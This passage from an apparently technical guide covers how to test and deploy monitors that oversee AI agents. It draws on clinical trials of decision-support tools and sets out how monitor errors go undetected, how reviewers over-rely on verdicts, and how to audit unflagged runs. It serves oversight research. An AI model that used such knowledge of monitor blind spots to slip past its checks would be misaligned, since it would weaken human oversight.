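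The clinical trials support asking a human reviewer for a provisional decision before showing the monitor's verdict, at least when a mistake would be serious and the monitor is often wrong. The reviewer should first see the user's request, the pending action and its likely effect. After they approve or refuse, the software can show the verdict and let them reconsider.

Having reviewers answer before they see the monitor's verdict takes little extra time. Fogliato's radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image in either order, and the physicians in Everett's trial who followed the instructions took about 15% longer when they answered first. But if reviewers seldom revise their decisions, as in Fogliato's experiment, the verdict adds little. The software should therefore send serious disagreements to a third person, as English screening centers do, instead of relying on the reviewer to change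 their mind.

Hiding the monitor's verdict is pointless if the reviewer sees only flagged runs, because they know the monitor flagged every one. The designer can mix in some unflagged runs. In the earlier example, adding 17 unflagged actions to the strict monitor's 17 flagged ones would double the reviewer's work to 102 minutes a day, still within the two hours available. It would also roughly halve the share of cases that contain a real problem, which could make the reviewer less alert.

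Few reviewers could form a view of a run of several hundred steps without guidance. The monitor can point to the steps that matter without giving its verdict on them, though its choice of steps is itself a hint. When requests are frequent and low-risk, it may be better to show the verdict immediately, if the monitor's flags are accurate enough to pass a test like the pharmacists'.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice lowered untrained people's accuracy by 14.6 points when it gave only a prediction and a confidence level, and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it. Wrong advice affected experienced physicians less. A reviewer who doesn't know the system the agent is working on may be more like the untrained group, so the monitor should give them facts they can check, such as the name of the server the agent's command would change.

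Reviewers may also read too much into agreement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. When a reviewer and a monitor read the same trajectory, both can miss a fact that isn't in it. Information the monitor lacks, such as details from a phone call with the customer, may therefore help the reviewer more than a second verdict on the same trajectory.

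## Testing the monitor before relying on it

AI Consult, the tool that reviews clinicians' notes in Nairobi, has had two large evaluations. In the first, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. In the second, the researchers did not detect an improvement in how their patients fared. Both results can be true because the first is a process measure, which counts what happens along the way, such as errors in the notes, while the second is an outcome measure, which counts how cases end. Anyone testing a monitor for an AI agent can use either kind of measure.

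### Fewer errors, but no proven benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, with half the clinicians at each clinic randomly assigned to use the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (95% interval 7% to 18%).

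First-check red alerts became less common among these clinicians but stayed at 45–50% of visits among colleagues whose alerts the software hid. Clinicians who saw the alerts may have learned to avoid the mistakes, or may have just learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

Two language models that also graded the visits found larger benefits than the physicians did. Treatment errors fell by 22% according to GPT-4.1's grades and 19% according to o3's. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work toward it. AI Consult is itself a language model, so notes written to pass its checks may also score well with another model. But the physicians' figure could be too low, because they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and random disagreement makes a real difference look smaller.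 When testing an agent's monitor, having a program or a person grade the results is safer than using a model similar to the monitor.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested the tool in a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without it. The trial counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

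| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients hospitalized or dead | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times those without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

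The notes did improve. A panel of physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. However, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been grading the tool's own text. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs, which affects patients more directly, showed no clear difference.

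### Why fewer errors might not change outcomes

Most of the errors in the first study can't have led to a treatment failure. Going by the figures, physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, while only 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. In those cases, a better decision may make little difference to the patient.

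Failures were also too rare for the trial to detect a modest improvement. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. If failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would have dropped only to about 1.7%. Detecting that would take about 85,000 patients, or nearly 130,000 after allowing, as the trial did, for similarities among patients of the same clinician. A 13% fall is well within the trial's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

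Clinicians also often followed the advice only in part. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. In at least 484 of the other 716, the clinician had followed some of the advice, so the panel presumably wanted them to go further.

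Better adherence might have prevented more failures, but no more than the 2% that occurred. Failures were rare and most errors were mild, which is enough to explain why the trial found no clear benefit but doesn't show that there was a benefit.

The kidney alerts in Wilson's trial also changed care without improving outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports the same result from a trial of 2,208 adults that combined an alert with recommended treatments.

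Outcome measures can mislead too. In the first AI Consult study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Patients given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got the drug they wanted. Similarly, if a designer judges an agent by user ratings, a monitor that blocks a harmful request could look like a failure.

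Outcomes are usually easier to measure for agents than for patients, because agents fail more than 2% of the time on many tasks and a program can often check the result. People testing a monitor therefore have less excuse for counting correct flags without also measuring outcomes.

### From silent operation to live tests

A designer can test a monitor in four steps.

1. Run it silently on real work, recording each intervention it would have made without making any.
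2. Run a set of tasks with and without intervention, keeping the agent, tools and starting conditions the same.
3. Estimate the recovery rate *r*, the disruption rate *d* and the change in success rate, with an interval for each.
4. Turn the monitor on only if the whole interval for the change lies above the smallest gain that would justify its cost.

Penda Health, which runs the clinics, built a silent mode into AI Consult, in which the software reviewed visits as usual but showed the clinician nothing. About 40% of these visits ended with red alerts still unresolved. A designer can use this figure to estimate how many alerts to expect before showing alerts to anyone. With an AI agent, the designer can also run the monitor silently to measure how often it flags runs that end well.

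The silent test should run at full load. When Penda introduced AI Consult, many simultaneous requests made it much slower than it had been in testing, and some advice came too late to use. Engineers reworked the software until it responded in less than three seconds on average.

If the monitor can only stop runs, finished runs provide most of the evidence needed to test it. Chen and colleagues fixed their monitor's settings and applied it to 120 recorded runs. They counted a stop only if it would have prevented at least one more call to the model, and they counted all the computation up to that point as used. The agent does nothing after a stop, so the recorded ending shows whether the stop would have prevented a success. A correction changes what the agent does next, so a monitor that gives advice has to be tested on live runs.

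Checking how well a monitor explains finished runs is a poor substitute for that test. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, canceled orders and adjusted stock. A second model could replace one of the agent's actions. The researchers restored the situation just before that action, then ran the agent five times from there with the replacement and, for comparison, five times with the original action.

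When GPT-6.1 Sol read complete runs and was told they had failed, the replacements it made raised the success rate by 45 percentage points. When it supervised the same 62 runs live, before their outcome was known, the gain was 31 points. In the live test, it often intervened early to make the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no clear gap between the two tests, so a designer can't assume in advance whether a model that corrects failed runs well will also supervise live ones well.

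The five live supervisors in the study also intervened on between 1 and 8 of 25 runs that were heading for success, and did almost no damage. That is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen runs that still succeeded at least four times in five after a restart, so an intervention was unlikely to make them fail. A pilot should use unselected tasks, including those the agent only just manages, or its estimate of *d* will be too low.

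### How little 50 tasks can tell

In the 50-task ALFWorld pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, one pass through the tasks gives only about five successes, so *d* is estimated from those five runs alone. The published figures are consistent with three passes, or 150 runs, in which the monitor spoiled 9 of 16 successes and rescued 16 of 134 failures. The table compares these counts with a typical single pass and gives 95% intervals.

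| | One pass, 50 runs | Three passes, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes spoiled | 3 of 5 | 9 of 16 |
| Disruption rate *d* | 60% (23% to 88%) | 56% (33% to 77%) |
| Failures rescued | 5 of 45 | 16 of 134 |
| Recovery rate *r* | 11% (5% to 23%) | 12% (7% to 19%) |
| Change in success rate, in points | +4.0 (−7.0 to +15.0) | +4.7 (−1.8 to +11.2) |

Even after three passes, the monitor might have been doing harm. The intervals in the right-hand column are also too narrow, because they treat 150 runs as independent when there were only 50 different tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task once is likely to succeed at it again, so the 16 successes may have come from only six or seven tasks, and repeating a task is less informative than running a new one.

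A designer needs about 600 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.7 points, assuming the same mix of rescued and spoiled runs. The full ALFWorld test had close to that number, with 606 pairs from 202 tasks, each run three times. Estimating *d* to within 10 points requires about 95 successful runs, which means nearly 900 total runs for an agent that succeeds 11% of the time.

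A pilot of 50 tasks would probably still reveal a loss as large as MiniMax's, which was more than 25 points on HotPotQA. A small pilot is therefore more useful for rejecting a bad monitor than for confirming that a monitor works well.

When an agent is reliable, *r* is hard to estimate because the agent has few failures to rescue. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from an agent that succeeded in 92% of its first attempts. From 210 attempts, they got only three failures that recurred when the agent tried again, and all three runs usually succeeded after a restart. The designer of a monitor for such an agent may have to collect failures from months of real work. Those runs can help to estimate *r*, but the designer has to use the agent's real failure rate to calculate the overall change in success.

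Vasudev and colleagues recommend that the failure rate exceed the break-even rate by a safety margin, but they don't say how large the margin should be. The interval for the change in success rate can supply a margin that shrinks as the designer collects more runs. Suppose an agent completes 420 of 600 tasks alone, and the monitor rescues 54 of the 180 failures but spoils 21 of the successes. The success rate rises by 33/600, or 5.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 8.3. If the monitor must add at least 2 points to justify its cost and delays, the designer can turn it on, because the whole interval is above 2. With 100 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 12.5, and the monitor shouldn't interrupt the agent while the designer collects more runs.

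The change in success is also a safer basis for the decision than *r* and *d* separately, because ordinary variation between runs distorts it less. For a safety monitor, the same comparison must weight prevented harms and spoiled runs as described earlier.

### Errors that a live monitor hides

When a monitor stops runs, the designer loses part of the evidence about its accuracy. The hypothetical monitor from earlier flags 67 of 1,000 runs, 49 of them wrongly. In silent operation, the designer sees those 49 runs end well, but if the monitor stops every run it flags, nobody sees how any of the 67 would have ended. Only two of the 933 runs that finish contain an error, so the monitor looks almost perfect.

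Retraining the monitor on these records will make the problem worse. If the designer labels every stopped run a failure, retraining will reinforce the monitor's false alarms. If the designer leaves the stopped runs out, the monitor will get no training on the cases it rated most suspicious.

Replaying stopped runs can show how some of them would have ended. Zhang and colleagues used replays to compare several actions from the same point in a run, and kept only the replays that matched the original run up to that point. Trying the alternatives roughly doubled the resources needed to collect the data. In a separate experiment, they tried only a quarter of the additional actions, chosen where the predictions were least certain, and still got 92% of the benefit.

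Corrected replays need to be compared with uncorrected ones, because restarting an agent can itself change the result. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A designer who compared corrected replays with the original failures would wrongly credit the monitor with those recoveries. Restarts gave consistent results in only 103 of the 143 runs the researchers considered, so one replay per stopped run is rarely enough.

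Replay is hardest when the agent works with outside systems that nobody can restore. Even when replay is possible, a small change can lead the agent to act very differently. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's first chosen action and let it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time. The designer should therefore compare the outcomes of many replays instead of matching them step by step.

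A patient's treatment can't be replayed, so physicians have to judge from the record what an alert would have changed. The panel that reviewed AI Consult's red alerts did a version of this, but its verdicts were opinions about care, whereas replaying an agent shows whether it completes the task.

### Withholding some interventions at random

A second remedy is to let some flagged runs, chosen at random, continue. The monitor records its flag but does not intervene, and the designer compares these runs with the ones where it did. The choice must be random because if a person picks the runs that look safe, the two groups will differ from the start.

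The first randomized trial of kidney alerts, described in the review *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, randomly assigned 1,201 patients to alerts and 1,192 to usual care. The alerts made no difference to a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death. A later analysis of the same trial identified patients who might benefit most, including older patients and women. That analysis needed comparable patients without alerts. Randomly withholding a monitor's alerts would let a designer do a similar analysis to find the kinds of task where the monitor helps. But patterns found after a trial need a new test, because some will be due to chance.

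If the hypothetical monitor withholds one intervention in ten, about seven runs per 1,000 will continue to their end without the intervention, so collecting 100 of them takes about 15,000 runs. If it withholds half, collecting 100 takes only 3,000. Either way, about 27 of the 100 will contain a real error that the monitor leaves alone. Withholding a larger share of interventions therefore provides the same amount of evidence sooner without letting more errors through.

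Some errors are too serious to let through just to test a monitor. In the first AI Consult study, staff filed five safety reports about patients whose clinicians couldn't see the alerts. In three of these cases, the hidden red alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of the patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. A designer should withhold interventions only when the run can be undone and a failure would do little harm. For payments, deletions and disclosures, the designer should use replays in a test environment instead.

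### Auditing runs that the monitor passed

Replays and withheld interventions don't reveal errors that the monitor never flagged, so someone also has to read a random sample of unflagged runs and count the errors that come to light later. Screening programs keep a similar count of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one.

Korom and colleagues ran such an audit. The physicians who rated the visits did not see the tool's colors, so the researchers could compare their ratings with the colors. The table shows the share of visits with an error, grouped by the last color the tool gave for that part of the visit.

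| Last color | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colors separated better treatment from worse, but physicians still found errors in a third of the treatment decisions that ended green. For the choice of tests, the colors did not distinguish good choices from bad ones. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden that weakness, so an audit should report each kind of error separately.

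Audits need large samples when errors are rare. The hypothetical monitor misses two errors in 933 unflagged runs, and an audit of 100 of those runs has about an 80% chance of finding neither. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of unflagged runs contain an error, a reviewer would have to read about 600 of them and find no errors. Reading more of the runs that scored just below the monitor's cutoff will probably turn up more errors, but the designer has to give those runs less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

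The choice of reviewer can matter more than the size of the sample. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases from the 2024 version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could rate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. If that rate had applied to the first audit, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The cases or the definition of harm may have differed, but people who did not help build the monitor should do at least part of every audit.
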